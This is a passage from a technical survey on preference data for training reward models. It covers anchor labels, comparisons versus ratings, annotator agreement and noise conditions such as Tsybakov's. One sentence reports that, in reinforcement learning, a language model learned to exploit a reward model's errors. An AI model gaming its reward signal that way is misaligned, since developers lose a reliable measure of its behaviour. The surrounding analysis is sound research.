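The anchor labels improved accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark for models trained on MultiPref but made little difference for those trained on HelpSteer2. Among models with 8 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry scored 72.6%, the two-number model without anchors scored 78.3%, and the versions with anchors scored between 80.7% and 83.1%. On HelpSteer2, the corresponding figures were 87.1%, 88.2%, and 87.6% to 88.8%. A smaller model lost little accuracy when it had only half the anchor labels. In reinforcement learning, the two-number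 model without anchors soon deteriorated because the language model learned to exploit its errors, while the versions with anchors remained stable.

RewardBench tests rankings within prompts, which the constant can't affect, so the gains there must have another cause. The models may have learned from a better teacher, since the reward model that supplied some of the anchor labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench. But that can't be the whole explanation, because one model trained with labels from a weaker judge scored 83.8%, above the judge's own 81.7%.

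### When the size of an improvement matters

Comparisons also don't record how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best language model if it learns only which response won. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

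To prove this, suppose training can produce only two models, A and B. A gives the better response to prompt 1, and B gives the better response to prompt 2. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, even though it is the wrong model for one of them.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the loss can be large. It treats training as choosing which of a model's existing capabilities to apply to each query. For example, a model might have three capabilities and face three queries that it can't tell apart. Capability A is worth 1, 1 and 0 on the three queries, B is worth 0, 0 and 1, and C is worth 0.9 on each. C is the best choice, with a total of 2.7, but it doesn't rank first on any query. Standard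 reward modelling, which here amounts to adding up ranks, chooses A, with a total of 2. More generally, for any model with m capabilities and any algorithm that learns from comparisons, there is an objective on which the algorithm achieves only about 1/√m of the best possible value, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The result applies to models that face far more kinds of query than they can distinguish.

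The first of two good replies in defence of comparisons is that both proofs need a trade-off between prompts. If a language model can give its best response to every prompt, rankings within prompts are enough. But real training does involve trade-offs. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training, the loss on 27% of them ended higher than it began.

The second reply is that annotators' errors contain information about the size of each reward gap, which win rates determine under the Bradley–Terry model. That leaves only c(x) unknown, and Whitfill and Slocum themselves prove that it doesn't affect which language model is best. Annotators needn't compare the same pair repeatedly, because a reward model can combine evidence from similar pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model and some smoothness conditions, a neural network's estimates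 of the gaps converge to the true values as the number of comparisons grows.

This reply depends on the Bradley–Terry model correctly measuring how much a preference matters, as well as how often people hold it. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake or without dangerous medical advice, so the two improvements have almost the same win rate, even though removing the dangerous advice matters far more. Zhao and colleagues also prove a version of their result for noisy comparisons that follow one form of the Bradley–Terry model.

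To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The payments were hypothetical. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a response. On a small shared sample, they agreed with one another about 67% of the time, while each judgement in the training data came from one person. In the theory's terms, the amounts are more detailed comparisons rather than labels, because they describe differences between two responses. They therefore leave c(x) free and can't locate a threshold.

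Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that it fits these amounts, and compared it with ordinary DPO in three experiments:

- In a simplified task, labellers judged pairs of models that differed on three prompts. Over 401 trials, the new method chose the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 trials where they disagreed, the new method was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.
- With simulated preferences, the new method achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. It received exact reward differences, which no human could provide.
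- With the real judgements, the win rate against GPT-4 on the benchmark Arena-Hard rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. The new method did better on substantive improvements, with 47.2% against 44.8%, but worse on improvements of style, with 55.6% against 66.7%.

The first experiment gives the clearest evidence that the amounts carry useful information. It also suggests that comparisons alone usually lead to the right choice, at least when the alternatives differ on only three prompts. The third experiment is closest to practice, but its results depend heavily on β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The table shows how often each method favoured the response the labeller preferred, first counting all pairs equally and then weighting them by the amount the labeller would pay.

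| β | DPO | With amounts | DPO, weighted | With amounts, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

In the weighted results, the new method does better at every setting, but its lead varies from 4 to 28 percentage points. At β = 0.25 both methods do worse than chance, which suggests a problem with the training or the measurement that the type of feedback doesn't explain.

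## Whether one comparison tells more than one rating

Developers prefer comparisons to ratings (labels on a scale with several levels, such as 1 to 5) largely because they expect people to find comparing easier and to make fewer mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that comparisons fit directly into models of choice such as Bradley–Terry. If comparing is more reliable, reward models benefit even when no algorithm chooses the questions.

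### Comparing and rating the same items

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the claim with seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to give a number for every item or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair.

To measure both formats the same way, the researchers turned the ratings into comparisons. They checked which of two consecutive items a worker had rated higher, and counted a tie as half an error. The table's figures come from a revised version of the study, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015).

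| Task | Error, comparing | Error, rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photo | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
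| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with one another.

Comparisons did better than ratings in six of the seven tasks. The exception, judging taglines, is probably the task most like judging a language model's answers. The revision also weakened the case for comparisons. In the 2014 version, the error for rated distances was 46%, which produced by far the biggest gap in the study, and comparisons did slightly better than ratings on taglines.

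The times are for a whole task. If the comparison version showed each item only once, it asked half as many questions as the rating version, and each comparison took between 11% less and 47% more time than a rating, depending on the task.

### How error falls with more judgements

A rating can take many values, while a comparison gives only a yes or a no. To find out which format gives more accurate scores overall, Shah and colleagues analysed the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest set of true scores.

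They assume that a rating equals the item's true score plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation s_R. A comparison depends on the difference between the two true scores plus noise with standard deviation s_C. Suppose a team spreads n judgements evenly over m items, or over all pairs of them. For large n, the mean squared error per item is

- s_R² · m/n with ratings, and
- between A · s_C² · m/n and B · s_C² · m/n with comparisons.

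A and B depend on how widely the true scores are spread relative to s_C, but not on n or m. With either format, doubling the number of judgements halves the squared error, and doubling the number of items doubles it. The format that is better for 1,000 judgements of 50 items is therefore also better for a million judgements of 5,000 items, if the noise and the spread of scores stay the same.

The theorem doesn't determine which format that is, because its constants are very loose. If the gap between the best and worst items is twice s_C, the 2014 formulas give A ≈ 0.00002 and B ≈ 10,000. With these values, the theorem guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if ratings are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons.

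A standard large-sample approximation, which is not in either paper, gives a more useful answer. For items with similar scores, the error with comparisons is about 0.79 · s_C² · m/n, so comparisons are more accurate than the same number of ratings if s_C is below about 1.13 · s_R. If people compared two items by silently rating both and reporting the higher, s_C would be √2 · s_R, or about 1.41 · s_R, and comparisons would need 57% more judgements than ratings to reach the same error. To do better than ratings, direct comparison therefore has to reduce s_C by at least a fifth from that level, or by 44% if each comparison takes twice as long as a rating.

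If we assume that all pairs in a task have the same gap, we can estimate the reduction in noise from the error rates in the table. The reduction is 39% for circles, 34% for piano notes, 20% for spelling, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. Comparing is clearly better than rating for circles and piano notes if it takes no longer, and for none of the five tasks if it takes twice as long.

Shah and colleagues also estimated scores from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a lower squared error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and distances (0.168 against 0.330), while ratings were slightly better for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons also ordered the items better in all three tasks. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one, was 0.513 for comparisons and 0.304 for ratings on notes,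 and 0.277 and 0.129 on spelling.

The result for distances is doubtful. Ratings had a tau of only 0.085 there, which is about what the original error rate of 46% would produce. An error rate of 20% would give about 0.6. The 2015 version corrected the error rate but kept the old tau, so the estimates may still be based on the uncorrected data.

In 2014, Shah and colleagues recommended measuring the noise in both comparisons and ratings on a few items with known answers before choosing a format. To do this, a team that collects preferences would first need some responses whose quality it already knows.

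### A constant factor instead of a better rate

For classification, the saving in labels grows with the complexity of the class, d. But in the analysis by Shah and colleagues, the proportion of judgements saved by comparing stays the same as the problem gets larger.

The difference comes from what each analysis counts. Xu and colleagues use comparisons to sort the items, then count the labels still needed. Shah and colleagues evaluate each format on its own and count every judgement. They also fix the questions in advance, so an algorithm can't concentrate on the items near a threshold.

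The choice of pairs can worsen the rate for comparisons but can't improve it. If workers compare each item only with its neighbours in a list, the squared error is larger than with evenly spread pairs by a factor that grows at least in proportion to m. The same happens if the items form two equal groups and only one pair links the groups. Preference data with only same-prompt pairs are the extreme case because no pair links one prompt to another, whereas ratings don't depend on links between items.

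### When a language model is the judge

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent estimate in favour of comparisons, finding absolute scores 4.5 times as noisy as direct comparisons. A language model, Qwen3-14B, judged 1,086 pieces of creative writing that human experts had graded from 1 to 5.

The judge's ratings had almost no relation to the experts' grades. When the expert grade rose by one point, the judge's rating rose by 0.028 points on average, and the grades explained 0.3% of the variation in ratings. Zhao, Zhen and colleagues divided the ratings' random variation by this slope to express it in expert grades. This gave a noise level of 35.65 for the difference between two ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. For direct comparisons of texts one grade apart, the noise was 7.85.

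Both numbers indicate a poor judge. The last column below shows how often the judge's ratings would put a pair in the right order, calculated from the noise level of 35.65.

| Difference in expert grade | Comparison noise | Comparisons correct | Correct order expected from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.85 | 55.1% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 5.80 | 63.5% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 8.13 | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| 4 | 25.53 | 56.2% | 54.5% |

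For texts one grade apart, a 4.5-fold reduction in noise raises accuracy by only four percentage points. For texts four grades apart, the noise ratio falls to 1.4. The ratio is also very uncertain because it involves dividing by a slope close to zero. With 1,086 texts, the slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to about 0.06, so the noise in the ratings could be any value above about 17.

Part of the problem with the ratings was that the judge kept to the middle of the scale, giving a 3 in 42% of cases. *Introspective X Training* (2026) describes a similar problem with a judge model that scored training documents. The scores bunched together on carefully selected documents, so the developers had the model compare pairs instead, with seven comparisons per document. Comparisons can help a judge that barely uses its scale, but this doesn't show that people have the same difficulty.

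*Elo-Evolve* also claims that comparisons need on the order of 1/ε samples to reach a ranking error of ε, while absolute scores need 1/ε². It gives no proof and cites only general works on learning theory. In that theory, 1/ε is usually the rate for learning without noise and 1/ε² the rate for learning with arbitrary noise, so the difference doesn't usually come from using comparisons instead of ratings. Under the noise model of Shah and colleagues, comparisons and ratings have the same rate.

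### When two responses are too close to call

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, argue the opposite about human judgements of generated videos. They say that two videos made from the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators who must choose between them add noise. They also reject scales with several levels, because annotators disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Instead, they propose labelling each video as a pass or fail on one criterion, such as whether its motion obeys the laws of physics.

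In a test of this, five annotators judged a set of videos both ways. They agreed on 77% of pass/fail labels and 55% of comparisons. Agreement corrected for chance, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for labels and 0.35 for comparisons. Agreement on video comparisons was also low in *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models. Its seven annotators agreed 67% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.27.

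The gap of 22 percentage points overstates the advantage of labels, because it is harder to agree on one of several answers than on pass or fail. The two figures for comparisons imply that annotators answering at random would agree about 30% of the time. With three possible answers they would agree at least 33% of the time, so there were probably at least four, perhaps including different kinds of tie.

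Agreement also doesn't measure how much a reward model can learn from a judgement. Annotators can agree completely that two videos pass without indicating which is better. Lian and colleagues recover some information by pairing each passing video with failing ones, including videos from other prompts, so a few labels yield many training pairs. On new videos judged for physics and deformities, models trained on cross-prompt pairs were about as accurate as those trained on same-prompt pairs (79.5% against 79.2%). But both sets of pairs came from pass/fail labels, so this experiment doesn't show whether such labels train a better model than direct comparisons do.

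### Training reward models on both formats

Three studies do train reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair of language-model responses. They first rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose the better one and marked how much better it was. The difference in helpfulness ratings closely matched the strength of preference, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded differences that the five-point scale missed.

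The researchers then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The best model for each format did about equally well, and the 0.3-point difference between them is within chance on a test of 2,985 pairs. Comparisons did worse than ratings when training ignored the strength of preference, as standard Bradley–Terry training does. Removing about three in ten pairs, because annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference, may also have put comparisons at a disadvantage.

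Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two datasets to train 40 smaller models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They wanted to compare base models, and they report each model's result relative to a Llama model of similar size trained in the same format, so their results don't show which format is better. The two formats also weren't evenly matched, because ratings covered several qualities, training on them took two passes through the data instead of one, and the researchers used comparisons to choose how much weight to give each quality.

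For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons of 182,000 pairs of videos and had the same annotators rate each video from 1 to 5. A model with two billion parameters predicted held-out preferences better when it learned from comparisons than from ratings, whatever share of the data it received. Liu and colleagues attribute this to annotators noticing small differences between videos they rate the same. However, the test favoured the model trained on comparisons, because the test data were also comparisons, made by annotators following the same instructions.

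None of these studies gave the two formats equal annotation time or cost, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. This matters because annotators have to read two responses to compare them but only one to rate it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds. A more detailed procedure, in which annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, so most of the time apparently went into reading and thinking. If so, comparing two long responses takes about as long as rating both, and comparing then has to remove 44% of the noise to be worthwhile.

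The same timing suggests that a team can collect both ratings and comparisons. Once annotators have read two responses, they can probably rate both and pick the better one in little more time than the choice alone would take. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model that learned from both did best, by 0.7 points. Ratings also give a model's scores an absolute level. Scores from the model trained on ratings usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, whereas those from their best comparison-trained model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

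## Whether annotator disagreement fits the Tsybakov condition

If κ′ = 2, learning the comparison rule first takes more queries than using labels alone. Whether comparisons can save queries therefore depends on whether human preferences have that exponent, a smaller one, or none.

### What the Bradley–Terry model implies

For a reward gap g, the Bradley–Terry probability is

σ(g) = 1/2 + g/4 − g³/48 + …

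Near a tie, the probability is almost linear in the gap, with slope 1/4, so a pair is within t of an even split if its gap is smaller than about 4t in either direction. For t = 0.05, that means a gap below about 0.2.

The number of such pairs depends on how the gaps are distributed. If the density of gaps at zero, f(0), is positive and bounded, the share of pairs within t of an even split is about 8t · f(0). This share is proportional to t, which matches the Tsybakov condition's t^(1/(κ′−1)) when κ′ = 2. If true scores are spread evenly between −3 and 3, f(0) is 1/6. About 13% of pairs are then within 10 percentage points of an even split, 6.6% within 5 points and 1.3% within 1 point.

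The exponent doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. The Thurstone model replaces σ with the normal distribution function Φ, whose slope at zero is 0.40, and this changes only the constant. Careless annotators don't change the exponent either. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and answers the rest at random. If the annotator judges 80% of pairs carefully, every preference probability moves a fifth of the way towards 1/2. The share of pairs within 5 percentage points of an even split rises by about a quarter, but κ′ is still 2.

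Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume a condition of this kind in their theory of reward models. The condition caps the share of prompts on which people prefer the best response to some other response with probability below 1/2 + t. The cap is a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), so α = 1/2 corresponds to κ′ = 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the condition also limits how often the best response's reward is only slightly higher than the runner-up's.

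This condition does not count near-ties between two mediocre responses, but near-ties are more common between the top two. If the scores of ten responses are drawn uniformly at random from a fixed range, the top two are about five times as likely to be nearly tied as a random pair. Luo and colleagues assume a value for α and do not measure it.

### How the distribution of gaps changes κ′

If the share of pairs with a gap below g grows like g^a, then κ′ = 1 + 1/a.

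| Reward gaps near zero | Share of pairs with a gap below g | κ′ |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps below some minimum | none, for small g | 1 |
| Density falls to zero in proportion to the gap | grows like g² | 1.5 |
| Density is positive and bounded | grows like g | 2 |
| Density rises like 1/√g | grows like √g | 3 |
| A fixed share of gaps are exactly zero | never falls below that share | none fits |

*Beyond Tsybakov* (2025) gives an example of the fourth kind for labels, and it works the same way for comparisons. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the preference probability is 1/2 + c·x^β, the share of pairs within t of an even split is (t/c)^(1/β). With β = 2 and c = 0.4, 35% of pairs are within 5 percentage points of an even split and 16% are within 1.

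Developers often discard close pairs before training. If they could remove every pair with a gap below 0.5, annotators would be right at least 62% of the time on each remaining pair, which is Massart noise. But developers have only noisy evidence about the gap. If they keep the pairs on which three annotators agree, a quarter of the pairs with no gap will survive by chance. With evenly spread scores, this filter lowers the share of pairs within 5 percentage points of an even split from 6.6% to 2.7%. The density of gaps at zero is still positive, so κ′ is still 2.

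*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tests a similar filter on grammar corrections, keeping only pairs with three unanimous votes from language-model judges. Four people then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones, and reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. The filter therefore helped but let many contested pairs through. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply automatic filters on a much larger scale, reducing 40 million pairs to 26 million. They keep a pair without further checks if their reward model already predicts its label with enough confidence. The remaining pairs are those the model scores as close or would label differently, which may not be the pairs that are close for people.

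### Pairs from one strong model

When both responses come from the same model, their scores have the same distribution, so the gap between them is centred on zero. A model that nearly always answers well also has little spread in its scores. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about 11% of pairs are within 5 percentage points of an even split, compared with about 43% if the standard deviation is 0.25. Pairing two models that both have this smaller spread, but whose average scores differ by 1, lowers the share to about 1%.

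In these examples, a smaller spread increases the constant but doesn't change the exponent κ′. The exponent rises if the responses to many prompts have almost no spread. For instance, κ′ is 3 if the share of prompts with a standard deviation below s grows like √s.

Some evidence suggests that models repeat themselves this much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures how similar responses to open-ended requests are, using numerical representations of their meaning. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 81% of pairs of responses from the same model had a similarity above 0.7. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the baseline was responses to unrelated prompts, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. It also finds that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more diverse. Neither paper's similarity scores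 measure reward gaps, and two nearly identical answers can differ in one decisive fact.

### Exact ties

Suppose annotators are equally likely to prefer either item in 5% of pairs. Then for every t, at least 5% of pairs are within t of an even split. But C · t^(1/(κ′−1)) falls below 5% once t is small enough, so no choice of C and κ′ satisfies the condition.

Exact ties seem likely. In *Artificial Hivemind*, two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes another source of ties, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. These are answers from people who have no preference but have to give one, for example when they rate a routine greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues think people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that non-attitudes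 are more common for abstract or value-laden questions.

Theorists could exclude exact ties from the condition, since neither order of a tied pair is wrong. But the learner can't distinguish an exact tie from a gap of 0.001, and may waste many comparisons on either.

Annotators often say that two responses are equally good. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), they did so in 39 of 96 comparisons of an assistant's final answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own past questions, written with and without access to facts about the person asking. They declared ties in 148 of 821 judgements, although the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. These figures don't give the share of exact ties, because one person may see no difference between two responses that most people would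 rank the same way.

### How often annotators agree

If a share 1/2 + m of annotators prefers one response in a pair, two random annotators agree with probability 1/2 + 2m². The agreement rate for a dataset therefore measures only the average of m² across its pairs.

Reported agreement rates vary widely. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people judged pairs from HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, and their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Anthropic had reported 63% agreement between its researchers and the annotators. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs, even though annotators could declare a tie. Each pair contained responses from two different models, which may have made the gaps between responses larger.

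An agreement rate of 63% could come from very different kinds of noise. Annotators might split about 75 to 25 on every pair, which is Massart noise, or they might be unanimous on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, in which case no κ′ satisfies the Tsybakov condition.

Cleaning makes the published figures even harder to interpret. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual votes behind the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, including votes on pairs that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

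Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for the newer HelpSteer3 dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five votes per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points on their scale. If five annotators each picked a winner at random, at least three would always agree, so this selection could make guessing look like perfect agreement on the winner. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes the same selection for ratings, and also the removal of annotators who often disagreed with others. Kappa for helpfulness ratings started low and reached 0.706.

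Some evidence suggests that disagreement is concentrated on close pairs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracks how people read the two responses. Annotators who went back and forth between them at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the paper attributes to indecision.

### How often annotators agree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. The last column gives approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if all judgements were independent.

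| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

We would expect this pattern if slight preferences mark small reward gaps, but the study is far too small to establish that they do. The ranges for strong and slight preferences overlap considerably, and they should be even wider because the 75 judgements came from only ten people. The rates also understate consistency somewhat, since a participant who chose a response the first time and "about the same" the second time counts as inconsistent.

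If participants decided afresh each time, a rate of 68% would correspond to favouring one response about 80% of the time on a typical pair. In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues, annotators either answer consistently or guess, and a rate of 68% would mean that they guess on 64% of pairs. The Bradley–Terry model explains the same figure without guessing. Researchers would need to repeat many pairs with both large and small gaps to distinguish the two explanations.

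Self-agreement and agreement between annotators also measure different things. Someone with unusual but firm tastes will always agree with themselves and often disagree with others. For an algorithm that sends each question to a random annotator, the relevant quantity is the share of the whole population that prefers each response, which is how *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a preference probability.

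### How votes split

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four votes each, and annotators could declare a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverge in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, where they inferred preferences from the helpfulness ratings.

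This much disagreement is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model. If true scores were spread evenly between −3 and 3, four annotators who each had to choose a winner would fail to agree unanimously on about 47% of pairs.

However, split votes don't always mean that two responses are about equally good. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of these pairs and traced most of the disagreement to matters such as length, format and ambiguous prompts, rather than to mistakes. The reason for a split doesn't affect κ′, so a pair that divides people evenly over length is as much a coin flip as a pair of nearly identical answers. Counting only pairs of visibly similar quality would therefore underestimate the number of coin flips.

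HelpSteer3 has 40,476 pairs and records the strength of each preference from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. In the general, science and coding subsets, the average strengths peak near −2 and 2, so near-ties look fairly rare. The multilingual subset has a single peak near 0.

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The company that supplied the annotators for the general, science and coding subsets may have trained them to give stronger judgements, while a different company supplied the multilingual annotators. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier. The source of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the coding prompts came from the same collection as the multilingual ones but still produced two peaks. If the company made the difference, the number of close calls that annotators report depends partly on their training, so the reported strengths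 are a poor basis for estimating κ′.

The human data with the most votes per pair come from *Artificial Hivemind*, which collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs. Votes were often spread widely across the options, and for some pairs almost evenly. The pairs are responses to 50 open-ended prompts, which we would expect to produce more close calls than questions with a correct answer.

### Why two to five votes per pair are not enough

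Four votes give a very imprecise estimate of how annotators split on a single pair. If annotators are evenly split, the share of four votes that goes to one response has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

Pooling many pairs helps, but the number of votes per pair still limits what we can learn. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) study a collection of biased coins, which correspond to pairs here, with flips as votes. They prove that t flips per coin reveal only the first t moments of the distribution of biases, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t, where p is a coin's bias. However many coins there are, every method has an expected error of more than 1/(4t) on some distributions. The error is the average distance by which we would have to shift the estimated biases to match the true ones. For four votes per pair, the bound is more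 than 6 percentage points.

The limit is even tighter for comparisons because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. The distribution of preference probabilities is therefore symmetric around 1/2, and the odd moments of m provide no information. Two or three votes per pair reveal only the average of m², and four or five also reveal the average of m⁴.

The table shows three distributions with the same averages of m² and m⁴ but different exponents. They are constructed examples, not estimates from data.

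| Preference probabilities | κ′ | 4–0 votes | 3–1 votes | 2–2 votes | Majority of only 13 or 14 out of 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| 44% of pairs exactly even, 56% split 89 to 11 | none | 40% | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| 65% of pairs split 67 to 33, 35% split 93 to 7 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 11% |

With four or five votes per pair, even a billion pairs would not be enough to distinguish these distributions. MultiPref and the HelpSteer datasets are therefore not enough to determine κ′ without further assumptions. With 25 votes per pair, the second distribution would be easy to distinguish from the first in a set of 500 pairs, and the third would probably be distinguishable too.

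### How to estimate κ′

No one appears to have estimated a noise exponent from human preferences between language-model responses. Li and colleagues wanted reliable preference probabilities for another purpose, but found that most datasets have too few annotators per pair, so they used ten votes from a language model instead.

Liu and colleagues come closest to testing this in *How Humans Help LLMs*, which plots the distribution of preference probabilities in four datasets. Most pairs in the PKU dataset are close to an even split, while most in the Skywork dataset have a clear preference. But Liu and colleagues derived most of these probabilities from reward models, which they calibrated to match the data. If the distribution of reward gaps and the calibration curve are both smooth, probabilities derived this way have κ′ = 2 whether or not human preferences do.

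Another approach is to measure separately how accuracy depends on the gap. *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (2019) does this for a task with known answers, in which online workers judged which of two items was closer to a third. The researchers grouped the questions by the true difference in distance and found that accuracy in each group closely followed a logistic curve. This supports the assumption that accuracy rises linearly near a tie. The result doesn't show how many close pairs a preference dataset contains, and language-model responses have no known true gap to group by.

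A direct estimate could proceed as follows:

1. Draw pairs in the same way as for reward-model training, before any filtering.
2. Ask at least 25 different annotators to choose the better response in each pair, in random order. Record separately whether they consider the responses equally good.
3. Estimate the distribution of preference probabilities from the vote counts. Tian and colleagues do this by finding a distribution whose moments match the data, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) studies a version that makes the observed counts as probable as possible.
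4. Plot the share of pairs within t of an even split against t, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. If the slope is a, then κ′ is about 1 + 1/a.
5. Resample whole prompts to find the margin of error, since pairs from the same prompt tend to be similar.

As t falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the share should fall by a factor of sixteen if κ′ = 1.5, four if κ′ = 2, and two if κ′ = 3. If it levels off as t shrinks, there are probably many exact ties. The 500 pairs from *Artificial Hivemind* would be enough for a first attempt, but annotators there could also declare a tie, so the analysis would need a rule for counting those votes.

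A precise estimate would take about 400 votes per pair, enough to measure the preference probability of a nearly even pair to within 5 percentage points. That is 200,000 votes for 500 pairs. A team could cut this by about half by first collecting 25 votes per pair, then collecting 400 new votes only on pairs that split 17 to 8 or closer. This would take about 90,000 votes in total if the probabilities are spread evenly, but the first round would wrongly exclude about 7% of the pairs whose true split is 55 to 45.

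Some learners adapt to the noise, so they don't need to know the exponent in advance. *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (2014) presents one for halfspaces, but it uses only labels. A team would still need to estimate κ′ to predict whether comparisons are worth the cost of collecting them.

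## Annotator errors that repeated asking does not remove

The exponent κ′ measures how evenly annotators split, not whether the majority is right. The theory mostly uses annotators' answers to define which side is right. Under Massart and Tsybakov noise, h\* gives each item the label that most annotators would give it, and the correct order of a pair is the one that most would choose. Under adversarial label noise, h\* is the rule in the class that contradicts the fewest labels, so it still comes from annotators' answers, though it can differ from the majority on some items. Only the comparison error rate ν′ allows for a mistaken majority, because Xu and colleagues check comparisons against h\* rather than against other comparisons.

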